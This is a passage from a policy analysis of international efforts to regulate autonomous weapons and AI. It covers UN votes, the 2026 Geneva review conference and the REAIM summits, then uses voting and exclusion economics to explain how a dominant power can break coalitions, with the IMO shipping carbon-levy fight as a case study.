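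Argentina looks more like a defector. It was one of the 40 states calling for new law in 2021, but it abstained in 2025. On the same day, it joined Israel and the United States as the only opponents of a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. The United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* shows that Argentina and the United States had both abstained on that subject a year earlier. Argentina's government has aligned itself closely with Washington since the presidency changed hands in December 2023, so a domestic election explains the shift at least as well as pressure over this resolution. Nicaragua, another of the 40, also abstained in 2025, and it votes with Russia on several other disarmament texts.

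### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met in Geneva on 16 November for the review conference they hold every five years. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. It objected to the role of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, and wanted them to speak only at the end of the session. No other state backed the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The delegates carried on informally. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reported that by Thursday Russia was demanding changes to parts of the draft report that had nothing to do with autonomous weapons.

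The conference ended shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. The parties gave the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus. In 2028 the experts are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. UN Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). Her view has some basis, because in 2021 the parties agreed only to consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures", and they have now asked the experts to write an instrument. But the experts must also reach consensus, so any state that objected in November can object again in 2028.

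The United States and Russia both opposed a mandate for a binding treaty, but only Russia obstructed the meeting. The United States proposed non-binding guidelines, to be drafted over five years. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, in *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians had acted in bad faith while the Americans looked for a statement that everyone could accept.

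Reports conflict on whether France and Germany wanted binding rules. The American broadcaster NPR, as relayed by IBTimes UK, placed them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for such rules. The Guardian, as relayed by Antena 3, reported that both preferred a non-binding agreement, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye. France was reportedly promoting a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, which could explain why reporters described its position in opposite ways. There is no recorded vote to check because the governments decide by consensus.

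### The case against a treaty

Opponents of a treaty argue that existing law already covers these weapons, a view Russia shares, according to the Russian news site The Insider. International humanitarian law does apply to autonomous weapons. Parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use.

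The International Committee of the Red Cross replies that people can't easily meet these duties with a weapon whose effects they can't predict or limit. A commander who does not know where a strike will fall has trouble judging whether it would be disproportionate. Existing law also does not specify how much human control is enough. When the opponents agreed on elements of an instrument in September, they accepted that some elaboration of the law could be useful. The dispute has narrowed to how strict the rules should be and whether they should be binding.

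Russia also objects to the General Assembly as a venue. In 2023 its delegate said the resolution would undermine the work of the convention's expert group (United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*), and Russia repeated the complaint in 2024. The expert group does include the states that build the weapons, and rules written without those states might mainly bind armies that have no such weapons. But the argument is weaker coming from Russia, which then held up the convention's own conference.

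American officials have a broader objection. In 2025 the United States voted against a separate resolution on AI in the military domain, after supporting a similar one the year before. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. The resolution provided for a three-day exchange of views, and the delegation was evidently worried about where such meetings might lead. Kratsios expressed the same worry to the Security Council ten months later.

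The hardest argument for treaty supporters to answer is that rivals may not comply. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, called this a "prisoner's dilemma" because governments want responsible limits but do not want to bind themselves while their adversaries remain free. Each side might prefer that both hold back, yet each does better by building the weapons if it expects the other to build them. Verification could ease this fear, but it would be difficult because the same drone might wait for an operator's approval on one mission and attack without it on the next, and outsiders often can't tell how much a human was involved in an attack. A government on Russia's border can take this argument seriously without any prompting from Washington.

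### The REAIM summits

States have also tried a less demanding route than a treaty, through summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) that produce voluntary principles. More than 50 countries endorsed the "Call to Action" from The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the "Blueprint for Action" from Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a set of 20 principles on the day, according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

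The figure of 35 is accurate for that day, but it overstates the fall in endorsements. Three weeks later RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, counted 40. The undated list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, has 45 names. Seoul had a little over 60, so the drop is about a quarter using the list of 45, rather than more than 40 per cent using the first count. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the document, which RSIS describes as a first for the series.

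Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe, and uncertainty about their future relationship, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. This is direct testimony of deference, or at least caution, although the delegates were anonymous and Dawn does not name the countries. Nobody in the report describes an American threat, so governments may have stayed out to prevent a quarrel.

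The longer list offers a partial check on whether fear of Washington was the main reason. If it was, America's closest allies should be missing, but Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and most of Europe are on it. Five EU members are absent: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, so deference and their own military needs could both explain their absence. But Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, endorsed the principles, as did Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. Estonia and Latvia later signed the September call for control of frontier AI despite American hostility to such oversight, so their reluctance in February may have been specific to weapons.

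Some countries missing from the Spanish list may have wanted more than A Coruña offered. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand are not on it, and all three belong to the group of seven that proposed treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch argued in 2021 that voluntary measures would clear the way for widespread use of the weapons, and a government that agrees has a reason not to put its name to a list of principles. Some of the missing countries may also simply not have attended.

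### Pressure, deference or interest

Military interest explains most of the opposition to a treaty. The main objectors make or are developing the weapons, and their objections go back years. India and Israel were blocking talks in 2021 and didn't need American persuasion. Six countries reportedly preferred a non-binding agreement in Geneva. Several of them are American allies, but Antena 3 describes all six as developers of AI weapons. Japan could be protecting its own programme or accommodating the United States, and its position would look the same in either case.

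Deference is a more plausible explanation for the outcome at A Coruña, where participants cited it, and for Argentina's voting. Public accounts of the votes and conferences document no bilateral pressure, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because journalists at a conference would probably miss a phone call between two capitals. In Geneva, however, there was also little reason to apply such pressure.

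### What consensus does to a coalition

A single state can block treaty negotiations under the convention by refusing consensus, whether the proposal has ten supporters or 127. A dominant power therefore does not need inducements or threats to stop the negotiations. Russia did not have to persuade or pressure Austria or Mexico to leave their group in November, and there is no sign that it tried.

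Majority voting makes a widely supported proposal hard to block. In October 2026 the First Committee's vote was 163 to five. To defeat the same proposal under a simple majority rule, its opponents would have had to persuade 79 supporters to vote against it, producing a tie at 84. In the full Assembly, questions that count as important under the UN Charter require a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. Under that rule, 52 supporters switching sides would have been enough to defeat it. Abstentions would have helped the opponents much less, because the Assembly does not count them as votes cast. To deny the proposal its two-thirds through abstentions alone, 154 of the 163 supporters would have had to abstain.

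Opponents have less need to split a coalition under a consensus rule, where any one of them can block a decision, than under majority voting. The treaty's supporters have stayed together in a forum where their opponents gained nothing by dividing them, so their unity is weak evidence of how they would respond to a determined attempt to do so. For the same reason, a calm G20 discussion of frontier AI would be poor evidence that the September signatories could withstand pressure.

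The consensus rule also lets reluctant members of the majority avoid committing themselves. A government can speak in favour of a treaty, count on Russia to block it and never find out what consequences its own support would have. If the General Assembly opened negotiations, or if willing states held them independently as they did for the landmine ban, that government would have to decide whether to join. Its decision would then matter to both sides, which might make offers or threats even to a small state whose position no one had previously needed to change.

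The incentive to apply bilateral pressure would still depend on what the majority could achieve. States can adopt a treaty over the objections of the United States or Russia, but neither would be bound by it without joining. If a dominant power expects the treaty to leave its weapons programme untouched, it may ignore the negotiations. It has more reason to intervene if the treaty's members might refuse to host the weapons, stop supplying parts for them, or make their use politically damaging.

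## How an outside power can split a group at low cost

Economists who study voting and monopoly have found that a dominant power can often break up a coalition by paying the states it lures away far less than the value of everything they give up. A state loses little by leaving if its exit doesn't change the result, and an outsider can sometimes arrange its offers so that no single exit does.

### Promises the outsider never has to keep

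*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004 draft, published 2007) begins with three neighbours who jointly own a green area. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and build on it, which all three would hate. The sale needs two yes votes. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the lost green if that neighbour's vote is decisive. Each neighbour is then better off voting yes, whatever the other two do. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer owes three pennies and no compensation.

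The same scheme works on states. Suppose that five states form a coalition that needs three members to succeed, and that success is worth 10 to each of the five, including any that have left. (A state that drops out still benefits if the others make AI models safer.) An outsider could break the coalition by buying three members outright, for slightly more than 10 each, or about 30 in all. Instead it makes a conditional promise to four of them: slightly more than 10 if their exit decides the result, and a token sum if it does not. The fifth state gets no offer and stays. Each of the four then faces these payoffs:

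| Other states that leave | Payoff from staying | Payoff from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 10 | 10 plus the token |
| Two | 10 | Slightly more than 10, all of it from the outsider |
| Three | 0 | The token |

Leaving is better in every row, so all four states leave and only one remains. No exit is decisive, because the coalition would still be one member short if any one of the four stayed. The outsider therefore pays only four tokens. If exactly three states left, each exit would be decisive and the outsider would owe the 30.

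The five states together lose 50. The outsider would have gone ahead even if it gained only 1. If a single state had controlled the decision, the outsider would have had to pay it at least 10. Dal Bó attributes this to each member's limited control, since the others can make a decision that hurts it without its agreement.

Suppose that each state also gains 2 from holding, whatever the result, perhaps because its voters approve of a government that keeps its word. The outsider has to make up this loss to every state that leaves, so it raises its promises to slightly more than 12 for a decisive exit and slightly more than 2 for any other. All four states still leave, and the outsider pays about 8 in total.

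The price does not depend on how much the states care about the result. If success were worth 100 to each of them, the outsider would still pay about 8, though it would have to credibly promise 102. But if the value of holding doubled to 4, the price would double to 16. In this model, members that dislike breaking ranks protect a coalition better than members that badly want it to succeed.

The price also depends on the threshold. The figures below are for five states, with success worth 10 and holding worth 2.

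| Members needed to succeed | Exits that break the coalition | Cost of buying those exits outright | Cost with conditional promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 36 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 48 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 60 | 60 |

An outsider using conditional promises approaches one more state than it needs, so no single exit is decisive. If a coalition of n states needs t of them to hold together, and each has a holding value of h, the outsider pays about (n − t + 2) × h. The formula fails when t is 1, because every member must leave and there is no spare state to approach. Each exit is then decisive, so the outsider has to pay every state in full. Dal Bó finds the same limit for committees, where the scheme works under any majority rule short of unanimity.

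### Pivotal members

Suppose a coalition of five equal states fails if three leave. No state is pivotal in advance, because one state's choice decides the outcome only if exactly two others leave. The outsider makes a fourth offer, one more than the three departures it needs, to keep any state from being in that position.

Suppose that two of the five members would stay at any price. They are too few to succeed alone, so the outsider can still break the group by buying out the other three. But it would have no spare, so each of those exits would be decisive, and the price would rise from 8 to about 36.

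The relative size of the members also matters. Suppose the coalition needs 60 per cent of its members' combined market, and one state has half of the market while the other four have an eighth each. The large state is pivotal unless all four small ones leave. The outsider could make conditional promises to all five for about 10, or pay the large state about 12. A diplomat would probably choose the second plan, because it costs only slightly more and requires just one conversation and no clauses about decisive exits.

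These figures apply when the outsider sets the price and the state can only accept or refuse. A pivotal state that can bargain may hold out for much more, up to everything the outsider would gain from the coalition's failure.

### Exclusive contracts

*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) describes a simpler method than Dal Bó's, which requires the outsider to make elaborate promises. A monopolist asks its customers to sign a contract not to buy from anyone else. In the opening example, there are 100 customers and a rival needs at least 15 to cover its costs, so 86 signatures keep it out of the market. Every customer would prefer competition, but one who expects the others to sign expects no rival to appear, and so loses nothing by signing too. If customers all expect each other to refuse, each does best by refusing. Either outcome can last because no customer gains by changing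 course alone.

For coalitions, the customers are states, the rival's arrival is the coalition's success, and the 15 customers are the threshold. The paper replied to scholars of the Chicago School of economics, who argued that such exclusive contracts could not be profitable. They reasoned that a monopoly price costs buyers more than it earns the seller, so a buyer would demand more for signing than the seller could afford. Rasmusen and colleagues accept this argument for a rival that could survive on a single customer, because each customer could then bring in competition by refusing to sign, but the argument fails when the rival needs several customers.

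In a 2000 comment on the paper, the economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston separated exclusion that relies on customers failing to coordinate from exclusion that a seller achieves by treating customers differently. Suppose that monopoly earns the seller 10 per customer and costs each customer 14, and that the seller needs 60 of 100 customers to sign. The seller can pay 60 customers slightly more than 14 each, about 840 in all, and earn 1,000 from all 100. The other 40 get nothing and cannot prevent the monopoly, even if they trust one another completely. If the seller needed 90 signatures, the same method would cost about 1,260 and lose money.

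Segal and Whinston also corrected the original paper's condition for offers made in sequence. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) thanked them in a published reply, but stressed that such contracts are normally too expensive to be worthwhile and that cheap exclusion works only under limited conditions.

*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010) sorts such tactics using two standard games. In a stag hunt, a group can catch a stag if everyone takes part, but each hunter can settle for a hare, and one who waits for the stag alone goes hungry. Each hunter therefore does best by cooperating if he trusts the others to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, which Brekelmans saw in the race for autonomous weapons, each player does better by defecting whatever the others do. The customers facing an exclusive contract are in something like a stag hunt, while Dal Bó's conditional promises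 put the voters in a prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to escape.

### Threats in place of payments

In the working-paper version of their article, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009) list penalties and the sabotage of communication, as well as bribes, as ways to divide a group.

Dal Bó rules out penalties by assumption, but the five-state example is easy to adapt to include them. Suppose the outsider threatens three states with a penalty of slightly more than 12 if they stay. A state can gain at most 12 by staying (10 from success and 2 from holding), so each of the three leaves regardless of what the others do. The outsider then has nobody to punish and pays nothing, whereas breaking the coalition with payments would have cost about 8. It needs only three states rather than four, because it owes no payment for a decisive exit. The value that members place on holding no longer affects what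 the outsider pays, though it raises the penalty that the outsider must threaten.

A promise costs the outsider money when a state accepts it. If a state defies a threat, the outsider bears the expense of carrying it out. Tariffs, for instance, raise prices for the outsider's own consumers. If all three states stay in the group, the outsider must impose three costly penalties or reveal that it was bluffing.

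The outside power may need the capacity to punish only one state. Suppose it publishes a list of the five states and announces that it will punish the first state on the list that stays. The first state is certain to be punished if it stays, so it leaves. The second expects this and knows it would then be the one punished, so it leaves too, and the same reasoning applies to the third. One believable threat has then removed three states. But this works only if each of them is confident that those above it will leave. If the first state defies the threat, the others have nothing to fear.

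### Offers made one at a time

An outsider that approaches states one at a time often doesn't need conditional promises. Suppose it visits the five states in turn, each decision is public and final, and holding has no value in itself. Breaking the coalition is worth 35 to the outsider and still requires three exits.

If the first two states refused, the outsider would need all of the last three and would pay each of them slightly more than 10, because the total of about 30 is less than 35. The first and second states can therefore see that refusing would not save the coalition, so each accepts a token payment. The third state does the same, since the outsider would willingly pay the fourth or fifth to take its place. Three states leave for token payments because everyone knows that the outsider would have spent about 30 if the first two had refused.

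An outsider that values the break less pays more for it. If the break is worth only 15 to the outsider and the first state refuses to leave, the outsider would have to pay two of the remaining states in full, at a cost of 20, so the coalition would survive. The first state therefore gets slightly more than 10, and the next two then leave for token payments. If the break is worth less than 10, the outsider cannot afford even one decisive exit, and the coalition holds.

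Rasmusen and colleagues describe the same effect with 100 customers and a seller that needs 90 of them to sign. The customer's loss is again 14, and the seller's profit is again 10 per customer. Once 70 have signed, the seller would pay 280 for the last 20 signatures it needs to protect 300 in profit. The ten customers before those 20 know this, so they sign for nothing.

This reasoning requires decisions to be final. If a state that has left can return, the next one has less reason to think the coalition is doomed. It also requires states to know who has left, which gives an outsider a motive to exaggerate the departures. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, a paper on bribes to committees, discusses the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa. According to a witness, Hoffa tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the others. A juror who believed him would have seen little point in holding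 out.

### The argument for fragility

These models support a general argument that coalitions are fragile, which rests on five premises:

1. The dominant power can deal with each member separately.
2. Members believe its offers and threats.
3. Members gain little from holding as such, apart from the result.
4. Members cannot bind or compensate one another.
5. The coalition is worth little to them below its threshold.

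If all five are true, the dominant power can break the coalition at low cost even though every member wants it to succeed. Each of the five can be disputed, but the dominant power may still be able to break a coalition at low cost when one of them is false.

#### Separate dealings

Members can refuse to deal separately, for example by negotiating through a single delegation, as EU states do on trade, or by insisting that any offer go to all of them on equal terms. Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, tested the effect of equal terms by having people play the exclusive-contract game in a laboratory. When the seller had to offer every buyer the same terms, letting the buyers talk made exclusion less likely. When the buyers could talk but the seller could discriminate, exclusion became more likely, and sellers turned to divide-and-conquer offers. A rule of equal treatment would therefore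 help a coalition, but the dominant power has no reason to accept one, so the members would have to enforce it on themselves.

Secret offers can also work against the outsider. *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (Miklós-Thal and Shaffer, 2016) examines buyers who cannot see what the others have been offered. It finds that the divide-and-conquer strategy fails under certain assumptions about what a buyer infers from an unexpected offer. The strategy relies on paying some buyers well so that the rest give up, which they won't do if they can't see those payments. Dal Bó's conditional promises avoid this problem because they make leaving the best choice whatever the others have been offered.

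A second outside power might bid to keep the coalition together. Dal Bó reports that free capture disappears when several outsiders compete, but can return if entering the contest costs something. For AI safety terms, this would require the United States or China to want the coalition to succeed, or at least to want the other to fail to break it.

#### Credibility

The outsider pays little only if its plan works. In the version of the example that costs 8, it would owe about 36 if exactly three states left. The coalition would have collapsed by then, so the outsider would gain nothing immediate by paying. Dal Bó assumes that the outsider keeps its promises, and suggests that a large company dealing with one legislature after another would do so to protect its reputation. A government that may lose office in two years has less reason to care about its reputation.

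Conditional promises also require someone to judge which exits were decisive. Dal Bó (2007) calls the ability to reward decisive votes differently from other votes a key condition. In a committee, the vote count shows which votes were decisive, but states often leave a coalition by falling silent or softening a text, and nobody may know whose exit was decisive. Dal Bó finds that an outsider who can base rewards only on a state's own choice or the overall result must fully compensate a bare majority. In the first version of the example, this brings the price back to 30, unless the outsider can approach the states in sequence.

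It is similarly doubtful that an outsider would carry out a threat, since punishing a state that has already defied it may do the outsider more harm than good. The history of sanctions is better evidence than theory of how often governments punish despite that risk.

#### The value of holding

Governments answer to voters and parliaments, and some will lose political support for giving way even if their exit from the coalition changes nothing. Dal Bó applies this to legislators whose votes are public. A legislator who can lose a seat over a single unpopular vote costs more to buy, because the outsider must compensate for that loss whether or not the vote was decisive.

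The protection works only if the public notices and objects. The outsider can win over the public too, by offering something voters like. Dal Bó describes an executive that promises public projects to whole constituencies, whose voters then forgive their representative. Lower tariffs could have the same effect between states. The outsider can also ask a state to push for a weaker verb in the draft instead of openly leaving the coalition. Few voters punish a minister for changing "must" to "should", so a state that dilutes the text avoids most of the punishment for breaking ranks.

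#### Talk, contracts and repeated dealings

Rasmusen and colleagues think exclusion is unlikely if customers can communicate easily, since each wants all of them to refuse and they only need to agree on it. They note that a seller can forestall such talks with sudden offers that expire quickly. But Dal Bó finds that talking does not help the voters in his model. The conclusions differ because the papers consider different kinds of offer. A customer who believes the others will refuse wants to refuse too, so reassurance can be enough. A voter with a conditional promise does better by giving in even if the others keep their word, and talks between governments would not remove that incentive.

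A binding contract would make the group more expensive to split. If each of the five states put down a deposit of 10 and forfeited it by leaving, leaving would cost a state 12 instead of 2, even when its exit did not change the outcome. The outsider's bill would rise from 8 to about 48. Dal Bó shows that voters who can fine one another can raise an outsider's price as high as they like, provided they have the money and someone to enforce the fines. He sees political parties as one solution for legislators, but states have no comparable body with power over all of them.

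Repeated dealings can partly replace an enforcer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that when the same players face the dilemma repeatedly, each can use its current move to reward or punish what another did earlier. An agreement that members keep because of these incentives is self-enforcing. A state that expects to need its partners next year, on a matter worth 5 to it, has 5 more to lose by deserting them now. If all four targets are in this position, staying in the coalition is worth 7 to each, and the price of splitting it rises from 8 to about 28.

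But the dominant power also deals with these states repeatedly. It can later favour those that gave way over those that refused, and most states depend on it more than on their coalition partners. Repeated dealings therefore help a coalition whose members already have many ties to one another, but may hurt one whose members share little beyond a statement on AI.

#### Value below the threshold

Some coalitions lose their benefits gradually as members leave, rather than all at once below a certain size. Suppose that each state that stays adds 2 to what each of the five states receives, so that each receives 10 if all five stay. A state that leaves then gives up 2 whatever the others do, and the outsider can't remove that loss by recruiting an extra state to leave. If one member leaves, all five states still receive 8 each, and the outsider has to pay again to do more damage.

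The outsider still pays only about 10 in total to remove all five members, while the states lose 50 between them. The payment is this low because each state counts only its own loss of 2 and ignores the loss of 8 that its exit causes the other four. A gradual benefit therefore means that the outsider has to pay something to break up the group, but not much.

A committee can sometimes defend itself by changing its rules. Dal Bó finds that an outsider cannot capture a committee for free if members can switch to unanimity after hearing the outsider's offers, since any member could then block the outsider's proposal. A coalition seeking compulsory testing cannot do the same, because its threshold depends on market size rather than a voting rule. It can, however, add measures that need few members, such as shared incident reports.

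## Threats: when states give way to economic penalties

A threat can break up a coalition without being carried out, but only if its targets believe it. In April 2025, most of the states voting at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, approved a charge on ships' emissions. The United States then threatened to punish the charge's supporters, and in October a majority voted to postpone the decision.

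### The Net-Zero Framework

The IMO's members agreed unanimously in 2023 to bring shipping's greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by around 2050, and the Net-Zero Framework was their plan to do so. Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero* explains that each ship would have had to lower its emissions per unit of energy. A ship would have paid $100 per tonne of excess emissions if it missed the stricter of two targets, and $380 per tonne if it missed the more lenient one. The payments, an estimated $11–12 billion a year at first, would have gone into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries.

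Members approved the framework in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The American delegation had left midway through the talks, according to Carbon Brief's *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (2025), and Saudi Arabia, which opposed the framework, called the vote.

Adoption was to follow in October and required a two-thirds majority. Only parties to Annex VI of MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, could vote on it. ENGINE's *Support builds for IMO framework amid US pressure* counted 57 such parties among April's supporters and seven among its opponents. If the same 64 voted in October, the United States would have had to turn 15 supporters into opponents to block adoption, leaving 42 votes in favour, one short of two-thirds. If it persuaded supporters only to abstain, and abstentions did not count as votes cast, it would have needed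 44 of the 57 to do so.

### The American campaign

In July 2025 the State Department drew up a plan to defeat the framework, and in August it formally approached 108 governments, according to a senior official cited in *How Trump pushed countries to postpone a shipping carbon tax* (India Seatrade News). On 12 August, four cabinet secretaries called the framework a carbon tax on Americans imposed by an unaccountable UN body, in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). They argued that it would help China by requiring expensive fuels, and would exclude liquefied natural gas and biofuels, in which American industry leads. They said they would "not hesitate to retaliate" if it passed.

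Officials soon specified the penalties. Ships & Ports' *U.S. Threatens Tariffs to Torpedo IMO's Net-Zero Shipping Deal* quotes one listing tariffs, visa restrictions and port levies. A week before the expected vote, a second cabinet statement threatened visa limits, port fees and sanctions on officials for states that supported the framework. The day before the decision, President Trump called on members to vote no.

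Diplomats described much blunter conversations in private. Nine spoke anonymously to Friedman, Bearak and Smialek for *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*. An Asian ambassador had heard that his country's sailors would be unable to go ashore in American ports, and Caribbean diplomats had heard that they could be barred from the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reportedly phoned several small Caribbean and Latin American states himself. In *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* (Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues, 2025), eight Europeans said that American officials had threatened national delegates with personal consequences.

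The White House and the departments involved denied making personal threats but took credit for the result. The two groups of anonymous witnesses may overlap, and diplomats who have just lost a vote have a motive to blame intimidation. But Washington's public statements alone threatened most of the penalties the witnesses described, so the dispute is mainly about the tone of Washington's threats and whether they targeted individuals.

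The Americans spoke most forcefully to small states, according to Friedman and colleagues. Each IMO member has one vote, so a Caribbean island's vote counts as much as China's, and the United States can punish the island with almost no harm to itself. Anita Mäkinen, a Finnish delegate, told Dialogue Earth that the lobbying also concentrated on "big flag states", where many ships are registered. Those states would have gained influence under a procedural change that the United States and Saudi Arabia wanted. According to CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025), the change would have meant that amendments took effect only once two-thirds of the treaty's governments, representing at least half of the world's tonnage, had formally accepted them.

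In its August warning, the United States threatened to retaliate only if the framework passed. A government that expected it to pass anyway could therefore withdraw its vote, avoid the penalty and still get the framework. Many did expect it to pass, and Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, said people had told him that approval was a foregone conclusion. This confidence may have made it easier for each supporter to leave.

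### The vote to adjourn

On 17 October 2025, before members could vote on adoption, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent. Lloyd's List and CIMAC both report these figures. The motion needed 54 of the 106 votes cast, so it would have failed if four of its supporters had voted the other way.

Blocking adoption would have taken only a little over a third of the votes, while adjourning took more than half. But voting to adjourn let a government wait a year without rejecting a measure it had approved in April. Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* notes that the adjournment also held up unrelated rules, including new limits on air pollution from ships in the North Atlantic.

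China, India and Kenya, which had voted for the framework in April, now voted to delay it. Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea moved from support to abstention, according to CIMAC and the Reuters report in Marine Link's *UN Shipping Agency Votes to Postpone Carbon Price Decision for a Year* (2025). Argentina, which had abstained in April, now opposed the deal, Terra Daily reported. It had similarly moved towards the US position on autonomous weapons. Kenya is the most relevant of these states to AI because it later signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier models.

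The full number of defectors was larger. Only 49 states voted against delay, so at least 14 of April's 63 supporters did not, and more than 14 if some of the 49 had not been supporters in April. New voters also affected the result, since 127 delegations took part in October, up from 103 in April. An outside power can win by recruiting states that had never taken a side, as well as by splitting the coalition.

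### Threats, arguments and political cover

Researchers at University College London (UCL) first read the switches as evidence that the American threats had worked, in a comment in India Shipping News' *Adoption of the IMO NZF delayed*. A week after the vote, the UCL Shipping and Oceans Research Group's *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions* (2025) was more cautious, calling American and Saudi pressure central but the full set of causes difficult to separate.

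Some governments had objections of their own. Delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea told Dialogue Earth that they supported cleaner shipping but feared higher import and food prices, and that nobody had settled how the fund would distribute its money. Tristan Smith, who leads much of UCL's work on shipping, called these concerns "very legitimate". His group estimated that transport costs for global trade could rise by about 5 per cent in 2028 and by at least 20 per cent by 2035, depending on how strict the rules became.

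American officials knew of these worries and used them. The senior State Department official described conversations tailored to each government's concerns, on themes that included food security and an "environmental slush fund". The official also said that some governments already had doubts and needed to hear that they could say no. A minister who cites food prices may therefore be giving his real reason, repeating an argument he heard from Washington, or hiding that he gave in to a threat.

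Hardly any state can serve as an unthreatened comparison, because the United States had approached 108 governments and published its threats to everyone. Differences in exposure provide a little more evidence. Most EU members voted against delay even though some of their own negotiators reported threats. The two that abstained, Greece and Cyprus, are major shipping nations with a commercial interest in the matter. China's vote is the hardest to attribute to fear, because China could retaliate. A source who spoke to ENGINE before the meeting said that Beijing was aiming for adoption and had no part in the pressure.

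Even so, threats probably changed enough votes to decide the motion. The margin was four votes, and diplomats described direct threats to states such as Jamaica and the Philippines. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that threats caused most of the switches.

### The return and dilution of the framework in 2026

Some states returned to supporting the framework once the October deadline had passed. At the IMO's meeting in spring 2026, 59 states accepted it as the basis for further work, according to the UCL Shipping and Oceans Research Group's *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework* (2026). Five of them had voted for the adjournment, and ten had abstained or taken no position. Only two states moved the other way, while 11 that had opposed the adjournment now said nothing. Adding these changes to the 49 states that opposed the adjournment in October gives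 51 supporters, not 59, so the reported total is approximate.

The United States had asked the IMO in March to end its work on the framework, according to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The framework survived, but no state had to cast a binding vote on it, and Smith remarked that there was no pressure to reach a conclusion. The states that spoke up for the framework in May showed that they still wanted it, but not that they would vote for it under threat.

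Without a vote, both sides could also claim to have won. The State Department said its coalition had opened the talks to proposals without a carbon price, and named Saudi Arabia, Liberia, Panama and Argentina as partners (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback*). UCL counted only 24 states supporting the Argentine-led proposal without a carbon price, and seven supporting a separate one from Japan.

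The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026) reported that, by September, observers thought at least two-thirds of states favoured a central system of charges and rewards, in principle enough to adopt a measure. But a working group in late November produced no agreed text, and several delegations now argued that compulsory payments fell outside Annex VI. The IMO used the day it had reserved for an adoption vote for ordinary committee business, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

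The December session approved a weaker outline as the likely basis for future talks. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the two emissions targets with a single one that would split in two at an unspecified later date. It also lets companies invest in emission-cutting projects, and possibly earn a return, instead of paying into the fund. Saudi Arabia and Iraq were among the states behind that idea. Ships would not have to comply before 2030. Tonga has complained that the text merely postpones "the major fights". Talks resume in April 2027.

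The supporters diluted the plan although most of them still wanted the original. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that most countries backed the original plan's core design, and Carbon Brief lists China among them. The supporters may have doubted that a two-thirds majority would hold in a recorded vote, or wanted an agreement that the large oil producers would carry out. Accounts of the December meeting focus on the oil producers' opposition rather than on new American threats. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) mentions the sanctions and visa threats as events from the previous year. Those earlier threats had given the opponents time, which they used to bargain.

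### Canada's digital tax and the global minimum tax

Canada gave way much faster, over a weekend. Its digital services tax took 3 per cent of the revenue that large online companies, most of them American, earned from Canadian users. The first payments, covering revenue since 2022, were due on Monday 30 June 2025. On the Friday before, Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax and promised a new tariff within a week. On Sunday evening, Prime Minister Mark Carney's government announced it would rescind the tax, and the talks resumed.

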